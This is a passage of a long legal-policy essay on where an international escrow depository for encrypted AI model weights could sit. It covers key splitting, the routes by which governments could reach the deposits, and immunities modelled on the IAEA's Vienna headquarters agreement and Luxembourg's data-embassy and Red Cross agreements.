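# Where an escrow depository for AI models could sit: host-state law, immunity and export control

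## What the depository would hold and whose law could reach it

In escrow, an independent third party holds something of value for two or more others and hands it over when the conditions they agreed on are met. House buyers use escrow for deposits, and software customers use it for source code they would need if the vendor failed. An escrow depository for AI models would serve states that do not trust one another. It would hold sensitive material from AI developers, such as the files that make up a model or the keys that unlock them, and release it only as a treaty provides.

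No escrow depository for AI models exists. If a group of states set one up, it would sit in a host state whose police could search it and whose courts could issue orders to it. The developers who send material there (the depositors) would each be subject to the law of their home state, including its controls on exporting what they own. The depository's suppliers would answer to governments too. How well the depository could keep its promises would depend on how far these laws reach.

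### Weights, encryption and key shares

The depository would mainly hold model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and the model's code can run the model. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions per system. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on public release of weights, explains that people who obtain the weights can reuse, modify or adapt the model. They don't have to repeat the training, which is the expensive part. Because weights are ordinary files, a developer that deposits a copy still has the model, and nobody can recall a copy that has leaked.

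This makes weights an unusual thing to put in escrow. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explore a scheme in which the United States would place money or AI chips with a third party and forfeit them if it used powerful AI to threaten another state's survival. Forfeiture would hurt the United States because it would lose the money or chips. A developer that forfeits a copy of its weights can still run the model, and the harm comes when someone else runs it too. Depositors will therefore fear disclosure most. The other treaty party will fear that the deposit will disappear or be frozen when the treaty entitles it to inspect it.

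Encryption can protect the weights from disclosure, but only while the decryption key stays secret. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted file format for weights, aims to make it computationally infeasible for an attacker who can copy and inspect the whole file, but has no key, to recover anything meaningful. It also assumes that a trustworthy service looks after the keys, and a depository would depend on the same thing. Police who seized the drives could read the model only if they also obtained the key. The keys therefore need a location and a legal analysis of their own.

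One option is to split each key into shares. In the standard scheme, devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, the key is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree k − 1 over a finite field, and each of n holders receives the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. Any k shares determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it. If five holders sit in five states and any three shares suffice, a government that compels the holder on its soil learns nothing about the key. Three governments acting together can open the file, but it stays shut if three holders refuse to give up their shares.

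Raising k to five, so that all five keys are needed, makes disclosure harder but loss easier. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this tradeoff for licences that switch AI hardware on. Any keyholder can veto a licence, and destroying one key prevents all future licences.

### Why treaty parties might want a custodian

The proposals give several reasons for putting a third party between a developer and its model, including control over release. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers can train and test the model, but nobody can use it outside authorised environments until an oversight body grants a key. That body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, and the rules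 could require several parties to authorise a release jointly.

Proof is another. Countries that test each other's models must make sure they are testing the right one, a difficulty that Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, place among the main obstacles to such tests. A sealed copy with a known date would give inspectors something to compare with the model a developer later puts into use. The developer cannot hold the only reference copy itself, since it could swap or delete it, and will not give a readable one to its rival. (Leaving the copy at home under an inspector's seal is the chief alternative to a neutral custodian.)

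Another purpose, the one Patell and Guest have in mind, is commitment. They acknowledge that the terms are hard to get right. If the custodian returns the assets on a fixed date, a state can wait until then and break its promise the next day. An aggressive state will write off a small amount, and no government will agree to a large one.

### An example deposit

Suppose a US developer and a Chinese developer each deposit the encrypted weights of a one-trillion-parameter model with an international body in a neutral state. At two bytes a parameter, each set of weights takes 2 terabytes, so the drives holding both deposits would fit in a briefcase.

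A body that only stores encrypted files needs no AI chips and no large power supply, so many states could physically host it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that storing sensitive data for verification does not appear to require significant research and development. The obstacles are more likely to be legal and political. In the example, the United States and China are each the home state of one depositor and a foreign power in relation to the other's deposit.

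### Five routes to the deposit

The host state's most direct route to the models is a search. Police, customs officers or an intelligence service could enter the building under a warrant or emergency powers and take or copy the drives. A state may exercise jurisdiction over what happens within its borders, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the ground governments commonly invoke for data centres. A criminal inquiry into one employee could be enough to prompt a search, even if the host is not hostile. Harack and colleagues point out that even where outsiders run the building, the host can limit which equipment and people reach it and monitor the signals that come out.

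A court in the host state can order the depository to produce or freeze the drives even if the host government doesn't want it to. For example, a rival company might claim that the weights embody its trade secrets, or a builder might sue over an unpaid bill. If the state's courts are independent, the government may have no lawful way to stop the case.

A home state can give orders to its depositor without going through the neutral state. The US government could deny the US developer an export license to ship the drives. Once the drives have arrived, it could order the developer to recall them, surrender its key share, or stop cooperating. The Chinese government could do the same to the Chinese developer. If the deposit agreement lets a depositor withdraw its weights at any time, its home state can get them removed by pressuring a company it already governs. Requiring the other treaty party's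 consent for withdrawal prevents this, but also makes a home state less willing to let the weights leave the country.

The next route is an order from a third state, one that is neither the host nor the depositor's home state. The third state may direct the order at the custodian, if the custodian has staff or bank accounts within its reach, or at a supplier such as the company that runs the servers. The legal basis is nationality, because a state may regulate its own companies wherever they act. According to Richardson and colleagues, the United States and China are among the countries whose laws compel their companies to answer government requests for data wherever the data is stored.

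Richardson and colleagues give an initial estimate of how often this could matter. In their dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% of the total value. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of projects. They also distinguish a legal claim from actual control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Still, a depository that rented space from a large cloud company would quite likely put the Chinese deposit within reach of a US order. If the depository instead kept the deposits offline, on its own drives and premises, a third state would have fewer companies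 to pressure.

The last risk is seizure in a war or after a change of government. Harack and colleagues say that a host state can always take a site by force, and that every verification scheme must assume this could happen. The depositor's own state might do it too. Patell and Guest worry that an aggressive United States with powerful AI could take its assets back. As a partial remedy, they propose that the custodian destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack on the rival, so that the attacker has to strike two targets at once. The threat of destruction is a much weaker deterrent when the assets are model weights, because the depositor has another copy. Destruction would still keep an invader of the host state from getting the files. Harack and colleagues allow for each party to hold a unilateral right to wipe a shared facility, but this would let either party end the escrow on its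 own.

### What each immunity stops

International organisations have long faced the same problem of working on somebody else's territory. They usually address it with a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the host state that fixes the organisation's legal position there. Four concepts are central to these agreements.

Inviolability forbids host authorities from entering the premises, or searching or seizing the archives, without the organisation's consent. The weights belong to the depositors, so there would be much less room for argument over whether the archives clause protects them if it covered documents the organisation holds as well as documents belonging to it.

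Immunity from legal process bars anyone from suing the organisation or obtaining an order that it produce something. Immunity from execution bars the seizure of its property to enforce a judgment or order. An organisation can have one without the other. If the depository agreed to let a court hear the dispute over the builder's unpaid bill and lost, the builder could ask the court to seize the depository's property on the premises, including its drives, unless the depository had immunity from execution.

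Agreeing to that lawsuit is an example of waiver, an organisation's decision to give up an immunity in a particular case. Waiver can open some of the five routes and blocks none of them, so a director who could waive immunity alone would be a target for pressure. Requiring both depositors' governments to consent would remove that pressure but make ordinary disputes harder to settle.

| Route | Inviolability | Immunity from legal process | Immunity from execution |
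| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search by the host | Stops it | Little help alone | Little help alone |
| Host court order | Keeps officers out, but leaves the order standing | Stops the order | Stops seizure of the drives if a judgment exists |
| Home-state order to the depositor | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Third-state order to the custodian | No effect on assets outside the site, unless that state has accepted it | Stops it only if that state has accepted the immunity | Same condition, for assets in that state |
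| Third-state order to a supplier | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Seizure in war or after a change of government | Forbids it, cannot prevent it | Cannot prevent it | Cannot prevent it |

A private company normally has none of these protections. It is incorporated under a state's law and answers to that state's courts, as well as to the police wherever it has premises. It can promise its customers confidentiality, but the contract binds only the people who signed it, not a judge or a police officer with a warrant.

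States create a treaty body by agreement, and they can give it the capacity to make its own treaties, including one in which the host state promises to restrain its officials and courts. Hosts have reason to agree, because other members are unlikely to entrust a shared institution to a state that can raid it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, is based in Vienna under an agreement of this kind.

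However, a headquarters agreement binds only the organisation and the host state. Any other state has to accept the immunities separately, for instance in the treaty that founds the organisation. In the example, the United States and China would both be parties to that treaty and could promise in it not to direct orders at the custodian. They would have to extend that promise to the suppliers expressly, since an organisation's immunity does not ordinarily cover the companies it hires.

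### Neutral institutions and sites in verification proposals

Arms control offers some evidence on how often states turn to a neutral body. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They report that multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors, who work for an international organisation, 47.4% of the time, against 4.9% for bilateral treaties. These are probably shares of mechanisms, because no count of 33 or fewer treaties can produce 4.9%. They explain the difference by arguing that two states can manage mutual inspection but many states cannot easily coordinate it, and that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The analysis came from a two-day research sprint and shows only an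 association.

A US–Chinese agreement covering the example deposit would be bilateral, and bilateral treaties in the database use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, which is not encouraging for a neutral custodian. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah, and neither side needed neutral ground. But the Americans could check trucks for banned missiles without learning how to build one, whereas inspecting unencrypted weights would reveal the model itself. That difference seems a better argument for a custodian than the historical record.

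Proposals written for AI favour neutral sites. Harack and colleagues describe a "neutral mutually verified data center", which a third state or an international institution would control and both sides would inspect and monitor. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. They think a neutral host state is probably one of the best options, and suggest building several facilities in different countries so that no host can extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. Using several countries would also work for a depository, since extra encrypted copies cost little, though each additional territory is another place where somebody could seize the file. However, their facility would test a model and then verifiably delete the sensitive data, so the data's exposure could be brief. A depository would have to hold its deposits through changes of government and perhaps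 through a war.

Others are less sure that the parties could find a site or an operator they all trust. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists neutral data centres that the parties jointly build and physically secure. But it describes verification through the chips themselves as especially attractive when no third party is trusted by everyone.

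No known proposal works out how the host state's law would apply. The UN board's brief does not cover the question. Harack and colleagues discuss seizure by force and the host's control over access, but not search warrants, lawsuits or the terms of a headquarters agreement. They take no position on whether an international institution is desirable, and they leave out its design because they consider institutional design and management a well-established field already.

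## The IAEA in Vienna: immunity by headquarters agreement

The IAEA's nuclear inspections give it information that its members would not share with one another, and it keeps that information in Austria, where it doesn't control the police or courts. Its headquarters agreement with Austria dates from 11 December 1957 and entered into force on 1 March 1958. The IAEA published the agreement in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959), and a depository that wanted to settle in Vienna would probably start its negotiations from that text.

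### Control of the site

Austria grants the IAEA permanent use of a "headquarters seat", whose boundaries the two sides fix in supplemental agreements. Austria must also ensure that nobody dispossesses the agency of any part of the seat without its consent. Austrian law applies inside the seat, and Austrian courts have jurisdiction over what people do there, except where the agreement provides otherwise, so the agreement's description of the seat as extraterritorial is misleading. If a depository operated on these terms, an Austrian court could try an employee who stole a drive from it.

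The IAEA can make regulations that override conflicting Austrian law inside its seat, if it needs them to carry out its functions. If Austria objects that the agency has exceeded its power, arbitrators decide, and the regulation prevails until they do. A depository could use this power to forbid its staff to disclose key shares. An Austrian disclosure law would then immediately stop applying to those shares inside the seat, even if arbitrators later sided with Austria. The regulations don't apply outside the seat, and Austria can still reasonably apply its fire and sanitary rules inside it.

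The agency may also build research and technical facilities of any type, and may locate them outside the headquarters area where efficient operation requires it. If the agency asks, Austria must arrange for suitable premises and include them in the seat, on terms set in a supplemental agreement. A depository could therefore keep its offices in Vienna and its vault in the Alps. But the vault would become inviolable only when the supplemental agreement took effect, so the two sides should have it in force before the first drive arrives. A vault in another country would need its own host agreement, as the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan did.

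### Entry, protection and national security

Austrian officials may enter the seat on official duty only with the Director General's consent and under conditions the Director General sets. The same rule applies to serving court papers and seizing private property there. In return, the agency must not let the seat become a refuge for people avoiding arrest, extradition or a lawsuit. It must also make suitable arrangements for utility workers to inspect and repair pipes and cables, which is a good reason to route them around a vault.

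Austria must also protect the headquarters. It must exercise due diligence against intruders, post police at the boundary as needed, and send officers inside if the Director General asks for them. If the power or water supply fails, Austria must give the agency's needs the same importance as those of essential government bodies.

Under Section 47, if Austria wants security precautions that would affect the operation of the agreement, it must approach the IAEA and the two must agree on them. The agency has to cooperate in avoiding harm to Austria's security, but Austria has no right to suspend the agreement on its own. A state hosting a depository would probably resist such a clause, since it might want to act alone if it believed that something in the vault endangered its citizens. The depository could best respond that it holds only encrypted files and runs no models.

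### Court orders, exports and staff

The IAEA and its property enjoy immunity from every form of legal process, wherever the property is and whoever holds it, unless the agency expressly waives the immunity in a particular case. No waiver can extend to execution, so a builder who won a lawsuit over an unpaid bill still could not have the agency's property seized. A separate clause protects the property from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, including by legislative action, so the Austrian parliament could not lawfully take it by passing a statute.

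The agency's official imports and exports are exempt from Austrian customs duties, prohibitions and restrictions. For a depository this would be nearly as valuable as inviolability, because a host that couldn't enter the vault might otherwise stop the drives from leaving the country. Austria has since taken on obligations under EU law, which may complicate the exemption. The agency may also use codes, and its couriers and sealed bags have diplomatic status. The bags are for correspondence and other official communications, so a depository would want the clause to name drives and keys.

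People are harder to protect than property. Officials have immunity for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, and they keep it after they leave. But the term "officials" excludes locally recruited staff on hourly pay, which could include a night guard. The 1957 text also gave Austrian citizens only the immunity required by international law as accepted by Austria. A later amendment guaranteed them immunity for official acts, according to the provisions quoted by the Austrian Constitutional Court (2021). The agency must waive an official's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. The Director General decides this, consulting the Board of Governors where appropriate. A depository should give key shares only to people with full immunity, and treat any disclosure of a share as always harmful to its interests.

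### Whether a deposit counts as archives

The archives clause of the headquarters agreement makes the IAEA's archives inviolable wherever they are. The agreement defines archives to include records, correspondence, documents, manuscripts, pictures, films and sound recordings "belonging to or held by the IAEA". The agency's general agreement on privileges and immunities, which binds the member states that have accepted it, also protects documents "belonging to it or held by it". On that wording, it wouldn't matter that the depositors still owned the weights.

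It is less certain whether an encrypted file is a record or a document. The word "includes" leaves the list open, and the list already has films and sound recordings, which people also need a machine to make sense of. The parties also agreed to interpret the text in light of its main purpose, which is to let the agency do its work. But an archive ordinarily records what an institution has done, while model weights are a commercial product, so a litigant could argue that a depository full of other people's products is a warehouse rather than an archive. A key share fits the definition even less well because it is a short random number that records nothing. The broad reading seems better to me, but a new agreement could avoid the argument by listing model weights, encrypted files, keys and key shares.

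The deposit might also qualify as property. In the clauses on immunity and search, property includes assets "held or administered by the IAEA in furtherance of its statutory functions". A depository could rely on similar wording if its founding treaty named safekeeping as one of its functions. If the deposit fell outside both definitions, it would be private property on the premises, and the Director General could let a bailiff take it.

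The Supreme Court of Canada read an archives clause broadly in *World Bank Group v Wallace* (2016). World Bank investigators had looked into allegations that employees of the engineering firm SNC-Lavalin planned to bribe officials over a bridge contract in Bangladesh, and they shared information with the Canadian police, who used it to obtain wiretaps. The accused wanted the bank's files to challenge the wiretaps. The trial judge ordered the bank to produce documents, but the Supreme Court overturned the order. It held that the bank's archives covered its whole collection of stored documents and that inviolability barred compelled production as well as search and seizure. The bank's sharing of some documents with the police did not remove this protection from the rest.

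This would help a depository that let inspectors examine one deposit and then faced a demand for all of them. But the files in *Wallace* came from the bank's own investigation, so the court did not have to decide whether a company's product becomes part of an organisation's archives when the organisation stores it. The judgment also does not bind courts elsewhere.

### The test-ban commission's version

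Forty years after the IAEA agreement, Austria signed another with the body preparing to enforce a worldwide ban on nuclear tests. The CTBTO's *Agreement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization* and Austria, dated 18 March 1997, repeats much of the older text but differs on several points that matter for a depository.

| Subject | IAEA, 1957 | Test-ban commission, 1997 |
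| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies | No exception to the consent rule | Officials may presume consent in a fire or life-threatening emergency, but must leave on request |
| Things kept on the site | Protects the agency's property, including what it holds for its functions | Also protects "other property thereon" from search and seizure |
| Archives | Includes documents the agency holds | Protects the commission's archives, records and documents, without defining them |
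| Technical facilities | Mentions research | Mentions research and storage |
| Secrecy of communications | Right to use codes | Right to use codes and "methods of encryption" |
| Austria's security | Precautions by mutual agreement | No equivalent clause |
| A side refuses to name its arbitrator | No remedy in the text | The president of the International Court of Justice names one after six months |

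The protection for other property on the site would suit depositors well, since it covers any drives kept there, whoever owns them. It would also make the argument about warehouses harder to make. The older agreement defines archives better, because the words "held by" still apply to material after it leaves the building. A depository could ask for both the site protection and the older definition.

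The emergency exception gives host-state officials a lawful way to enter without first getting permission. Few hosts would agree to make firefighters wait for permission while a building burned, so a depository should expect some version of this exception. The depository could install fire suppression that works without outside help and have a staff member accompany anyone who enters. If it kept enough of the key shares elsewhere, officials who copied a drive during a false alarm would be unable to read it.

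Under both agreements, three arbitrators settle disputes between the organisation and Austria. Each side names one, and those two choose the third. The 1957 text lets the president of the International Court of Justice appoint the third arbitrator after six months of disagreement, but does not deal with a government that never names its own arbitrator. The 1997 text covers that case and bars Austrian nationals from serving as the third arbitrator.

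Both agreements also require Austria to give the IAEA and the test-ban commission any better terms it grants another intergovernmental organisation. This could make Austria less willing to offer a depository new protections.

### Staff disputes in Austrian and European courts

Employees have brought most of the litigation about these immunities. The leading European case is *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999). Two programmers placed by outside firms at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt claimed that German law made them employees of the agency. The German courts refused to hear their claims because the agency had immunity. The European Court of Human Rights found no breach of the right to a court under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It gave weight to the fact that the two men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, since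 the agency had its own appeals board.

In 2015 a former IAEA employee used this test to challenge the headquarters agreement. Tichy's *The impact of the ECHR on Austria's practice as host state* describes the challenge from the perspective of the Austrian foreign ministry's lawyers. The IAEA let staff take complaints to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), but the former employee argued that the tribunal was no substitute for a court because its judges served short renewable terms, complainants couldn't examine every document, and it usually refused public hearings.

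The Austrian Constitutional Court (2016) rejected her challenge without ruling on the quality of the tribunal. She had challenged only the headquarters agreement, but the agency's immunity also rested on its founding Statute, so she could not have sued even if she had won. The employment claim seems to have failed as well. *International Atomic Energy Agency Immunity Case* (2021), a law report, dates the Austrian decision to 18 August 2016 and notes that the claimant had access to the ILO tribunal. The Austrian Supreme Court (2021) later cited a 2016 judgment, apparently the same one, for the view that *Waite and Kennedy* does not require national courts to disregard an organisation's immunity.

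The employee sued again in 2019, for €10,916.43, a higher job grade, damages and a disability pension. The labour court dismissed the suit, and the Austrian Constitutional Court rejected another challenge in 2021. A further challenge in 2023 covered the Statute, the immunity from legal process and the inviolability of the seat. The Austrian Constitutional Court (2023) declined to take it up because it had too little prospect of success. The headquarters agreement obliges the IAEA to provide ways of settling private disputes, and its staff can go to the ILO tribunal.

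By contrast, the Austrian Constitutional Court held in 2022 that the immunity of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, which also has its seat in Vienna, violated Article 6 because the headquarters agreement contained no safeguard. OPEC had dismissed an employee without notice in December 2017, and he sued for his pay. In what appears to be the same dispute, the Supreme Court had upheld the immunity, partly because the staff rules provided an internal complaints procedure.

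The case began as a pay dispute, but the remedy went well beyond employment. The Austrian Constitutional Court (2022) declared unconstitutional the immunity from legal process in OPEC's headquarters agreement and the two clauses that kept officials and court papers out of the building. It told Austrian authorities to stop applying these provisions after 30 September 2024. The dispute had thus come close to removing the rule that kept the police outside. In the 2021 IAEA case, the Austrian government had itself argued that a proper challenge would have to include the inviolability of the seat, since officials cannot serve court papers there. OPEC's separate clauses on archives and on the search of its property survived.

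Austria and OPEC fixed the agreement in time through a protocol of 16 January 2024, which makes the decisions of a dispute mechanism final and binding (Austrian Parliament, 2024). Austria had already taken a similar approach with the OPEC Fund for International Development, in an amendment in force since August 2020. According to Tichy, the amendment lets private parties take the fund to a single arbitrator if they have agreed on no other method, while employees use an internal mechanism that must protect their rights.

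A depository should write legal remedies into its headquarters agreement from the start. Staff could take disputes to the ILO tribunal, and builders and suppliers could go to arbitration. The tribunal and the arbitrators could award money, but the agreement should bar them from ordering anyone to produce or release a deposit. The founding treaty should also grant the depository's immunities, since having two legal bases protected the IAEA in 2016.

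Even a well-drafted immunity may not stop a court from making a mistake. In a case reported on the Austrian legal database JUSLINE, the first court issued an injunction to stop an international organisation from drawing on a contract guarantee, and the organisation then objected that it had absolute immunity. Austrian courts must check their jurisdiction at every stage, and the Supreme Court can annul even a final judgment if an immunity comes to light later. That remedy works for money, but if a court order has already led someone to disclose a key, annulling the order won't make the key secret again.

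### Immunity outside Austria

The Austrian Supreme Court treats an international organisation's immunity as absolute within the limits of its functions. Foreign states have less immunity than organisations, because Austrian courts can hear cases about a state's private-law dealings. US law is less favourable to organisations.

In *Jam v International Finance Corporation* (2019), farmers and fishermen from Gujarat in India sued the World Bank Group's private-sector lender in Washington over pollution from a coal-fired power plant it had helped to finance. The lender claimed virtually absolute immunity under a US statute of 1945. The Supreme Court rejected that claim by seven votes to one. It held that the statute gives international organisations the same immunity from suit that foreign governments have today, which doesn't cover certain commercial activities connected with the United States.

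A depository that charged developers for storage could look commercial. A separate clause of the 1945 statute does make the archives of international organisations inviolable, but the statute applies only to organisations the president has designated, and the president can withdraw the designation. The Supreme Court noted in *Jam* that an organisation's founding treaty can grant a wider immunity. In the example of a US and a Chinese deposit, the two governments should therefore define the immunity in the founding treaty and make sure their courts can apply it.

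The IAEA's Statute would be too vague a model for a depository's immunities. It entitles the agency to the immunities it needs for its functions in each member state, and leaves the details to separate agreements. Under similar wording, each government could decide for itself which immunities a depository needed.

### When the host wants the guest to leave

Austria cannot lawfully expel the IAEA under the headquarters agreement, which ends only if both sides consent or the agency moves its permanent headquarters out of the country. The test-ban agreement adds a third condition, expiring at the end of the first conference of the states that have joined the treaty.

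But a host state can make an organisation's position difficult without breaking an agreement or raiding its building. KAICIID, a Saudi-funded centre for dialogue between religions, opened in Vienna in 2012 as an intergovernmental organisation. In June 2019 the Austrian parliament called on the government to close it, amid criticism of Saudi Arabia's human rights record. Vindobona's *Headquarters Agreement*, a page of news summaries, reported in November 2021 that the centre had completed its move to Lisbon under a new agreement with Portugal.

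The IAEA is much less exposed to this kind of pressure because it has a broad membership and Austria values its role as a host. According to Vindobona, international organisations secure 19,000 jobs in Austria and add €1.35 billion a year to its economy. A depository would employ few people and could quickly become unpopular if the public learned that it held a dangerous model, so it should plan how it would leave before it moves in.

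A depository leaving its host state would need its existing protections to last until the last drive had left. The IAEA agreement keeps some provisions in force after a move, for the orderly end of operations and the disposal of "its property" in Austria, but sets no period. The wide definition of property, which includes things the agency holds but does not own, applies to a different part of the agreement. A depositor's drives might therefore lose protection during the move. A depository's exit clause should name the deposits, set a notice period of perhaps two years, and guarantee the drives free passage to the border.

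The depository would also need another host if it had to leave Austria. KAICIID had to conclude a new headquarters agreement when it moved to Lisbon. A depository could instead sign an agreement with a second host at the outset and keep an encrypted copy of the weights there, so that it would already have a vault to move to. The home states would also have to approve the second country in advance, because an export licence for Austria might not allow the weights to go to Portugal.

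Leaving two more decisions until a crisis would be dangerous. The IAEA alone decides whether to move its headquarters, but a depository should need the consent of both treaty parties to move. Otherwise, one of them could use a move to delay an inspection. And if the host ordered the depository to leave within a week, arbitration would come too late, because appointing the arbitrators can itself take six months. The parties could borrow the IAEA agreement's rule for disputed regulations, under which the agency's position prevails until the arbitrators decide. The depository would then stay in place and keep its immunities while the case was pending.

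## Luxembourg: data embassies and the Red Cross data centre

The negotiators of the IAEA's 1957 agreement had paper, film and sound recordings in mind, so a depository in Vienna might have to persuade a court that encrypted weights are archives. Luxembourg has since signed several agreements that deal with servers directly. Its 2017 agreement with Estonia protects copies of government databases. Its 2022 agreement with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works in war zones, protects the ICRC's records and also covers rented machines, files held by contractors, and hacking by the host.

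### What Estonia keeps there

In 2007, cyberattacks took down 58 Estonian websites at once, including those of the government and several banks, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Estonia lost no information, but the attacks strengthened the case for keeping copies abroad. ITPro's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* reports that Estonian diplomats used to carry hard drives of critical data to the country's embassies, and that the government then looked for a permanent site. Allan Allmere, an adviser at Estonia's justice and digital ministry, told ITPro that two European countries were open to hosting it. He said Luxembourg won partly for the flexibility of a small country and partly for its data centres, which had the highest grade of fault tolerance.

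The Estonian government's showcase for its digital services, e-Estonia (2020), listed ten datasets for the "data embassy":

- the population, identity-document, business, taxpayer and pension registers
- the land register and the cadastre
- the court system's files
- the treasury's information system
- the State Gazette.

With these databases, a government in exile could still establish who its citizens were and who owned what. Euronews (2019) reported that Estonia moved the first four in June 2019 and expected to move the other six by September. Estonia has since added more, and in 2026 it added a live government cloud that agencies can run services from.

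Each ministry prepares a full backup, which is encrypted and sent to Luxembourg over a private connection. The ministries can download the data at any time, but nobody can alter or delete it, and each ministry must test once a year that it can restore its systems from the backup. A depository could adopt the ban on changes to stop a developer from secretly replacing a deposited model. The yearly test is harder to adopt, because restoring a model means decrypting it. The depository could at least check the file for damage by recomputing its cryptographic fingerprint and comparing it with the one recorded at deposit.

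### Why the Vienna Convention was not enough

Estonia might have tried to treat its servers as part of its embassy, protected by the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. The preamble to the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* puts the arrangement "in the spirit of" the convention but calls the convention "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data, without giving reasons. Agnes Kasper, who heads the law branch of NATO's cyber defence centre, told ITPro that the convention predates the cyber age and doesn't directly address such arrangements, so the two states had to write specific conditions into a separate agreement.

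The convention protects buildings used for the purposes of a diplomatic mission, and the mission's archives. A server room without diplomats may not count as part of a mission, and a national land register is not clearly part of a mission's archives. Luxembourg could have accepted a broad reading on both points, but a later government or a judge might have rejected it. The 2017 agreement removes the doubt by declaring that the room is inviolable and that the data count as archives.

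No clause in the agreement makes the data centre the sovereign territory of the country that owns the data, so Luxembourg's government website overstates the position when it describes such data centres that way. The agreement applies international and EU law, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg's own laws. Even an ordinary embassy stands on the host's territory. e-Estonia more carefully describes the site as "not an embassy in the traditional diplomatic sense".

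### The terms of the Estonian agreement

Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in a data centre, in full working condition, and gives Estonia's authorised representative access to it. Estonia pays for the lease, but the treaty doesn't set the price, which the two governments' technical authorities agree on separately. A depository's founders might want their treaty to include at least a formula for the rent, because a host that could raise it freely could force the depository out without interfering with the drives.

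The space is exempt from search, requisition, attachment (seizure to secure a claim) and execution. No Luxembourg official, whether from the courts, the army, the police or the administration, may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. Unlike the test-ban commission's agreement with Austria, it doesn't oblige officials to leave on request. Luxembourg must protect the space against intrusion and damage to the same standard as its own.

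Estonia's equipment and licences are immune from every form of legal process. Everything Estonia stores on the premises counts as its archives, whatever the content, and those archives are inviolable. This wording would defeat the argument that a vault full of models is a warehouse rather than an archive. If Estonia put model weights on its servers, they would become Estonian archives by definition, although Luxembourg could object under Article 7, which forbids uses incompatible with the agreement's purpose.

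The agreement defines force majeure as an unforeseeable event, beyond the parties' control and not due to their error or negligence, that prevents them from meeting their obligations. The term appears in only one other clause, which gives the premises the same priority as diplomatic missions if such an event interrupts communications. The agreement does not use it to excuse a party that cannot perform, so Estonia and Luxembourg would have to look to general international law to decide whether a flood or an invasion excused Luxembourg from guarding the servers.

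If the two sides don't settle a dispute by negotiation, it goes to three arbitrators. Each side has two months to appoint one, and those two arbitrators choose a third who is a national of neither country. If any arbitrator has not been appointed three months after notice of the request for arbitration, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. As under the test-ban agreement, neither side can block arbitration by refusing to appoint.

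Either party can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand over the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them as it protects its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. The drafters evidently had in mind an occupied Estonia, whose government might be hard to locate or might have a rival.

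The agreement protects rooms, machines, data and couriers, but gives no immunity to the technicians who run the servers. Unless they had diplomatic status or some other protection, a Luxembourg prosecutor could summon them and ask for a password. Encryption reduces this danger if nobody in Luxembourg has the keys. Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, recommends in ITPro that the keys stay in the state that owns the data. A depository could not simply follow his advice, because a home state that held the only key could refuse to release it when the treaty required an inspection.

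### The Red Cross agreement, article by article

The ICRC is an unusual party to such a treaty because it is a private association under Swiss law, founded by a group of individuals in 1863 and still governed by an assembly of Swiss citizens. But states have given it tasks in the Geneva Conventions, and more than 110 of them grant it privileges and immunities. Luxembourg promises to treat it no less favourably than an intergovernmental organisation. A foundation running a depository might seek the same promise, but the ICRC could support its case with a treaty mandate and over a century of practice.

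In January 2022 the ICRC discovered a cyberattack that had affected the data of 500,000 people it was helping. A Luxembourg official later told a parliamentary committee that this had been a turning point for the organisation, according to the minutes in Asselborn's *Projet de loi 8093* (2024), the parliamentary file on Luxembourg's agreement with the ICRC. The two sides signed the agreement on 1 June 2022. Raab-Gray and Marelli's *Inviolability in the digital era* (2025) dates its entry into force to 5 September 2023, the date of the law approving it. The text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l'Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022).

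Article 3 gives the ICRC, its property and its assets immunity from legal process, wherever they are and whoever holds them, unless the ICRC waives that immunity in writing in a particular case. Article 4 makes the ICRC's premises inviolable, whoever owns them, and protects its property from search, confiscation and every other form of official interference, including legislation. Luxembourg must also not interfere "by cyber means".

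The data centre has its own set of articles, which borrow heavily from the Estonian text:

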